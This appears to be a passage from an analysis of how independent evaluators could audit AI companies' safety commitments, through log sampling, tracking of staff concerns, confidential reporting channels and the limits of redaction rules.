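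Evaluators could also measure compliance without relying on staff to report problems. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by staff. Evaluators with access to the logs could draw a random sample of 200 training runs and check whether each had the required tests and approvals. If 90% did, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. They could repeat the check after the commitments were rewritten to see whether compliance had changed, although other changes at the company might explain any difference.

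To assess speaking up, evaluators could follow a sample of staff concerns from the first message to the final decision, recording how long each took and whether anything changed. They could also estimate the share of problems that goes unreported by comparing the problems they find in the logs with those staff had reported. The same logs might help a company identify an anonymous reporter, so the evaluators would need a reporting channel the company can't monitor.

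The evaluators' independence has limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can redact confidential information, ask for delays and agree the scope of each assessment in advance. Staff also have to be willing to talk to the evaluators. After Korbak's account of why he lost his job, an OpenAI researcher could reasonably hesitate before answering METR's questions. The rule on what staff may tell evaluators would therefore be a good first text to test. The evaluators could give staff ten examples of information, ask which ones they may share, and see how often the staff's answers match each other and those of the company's lawyers.
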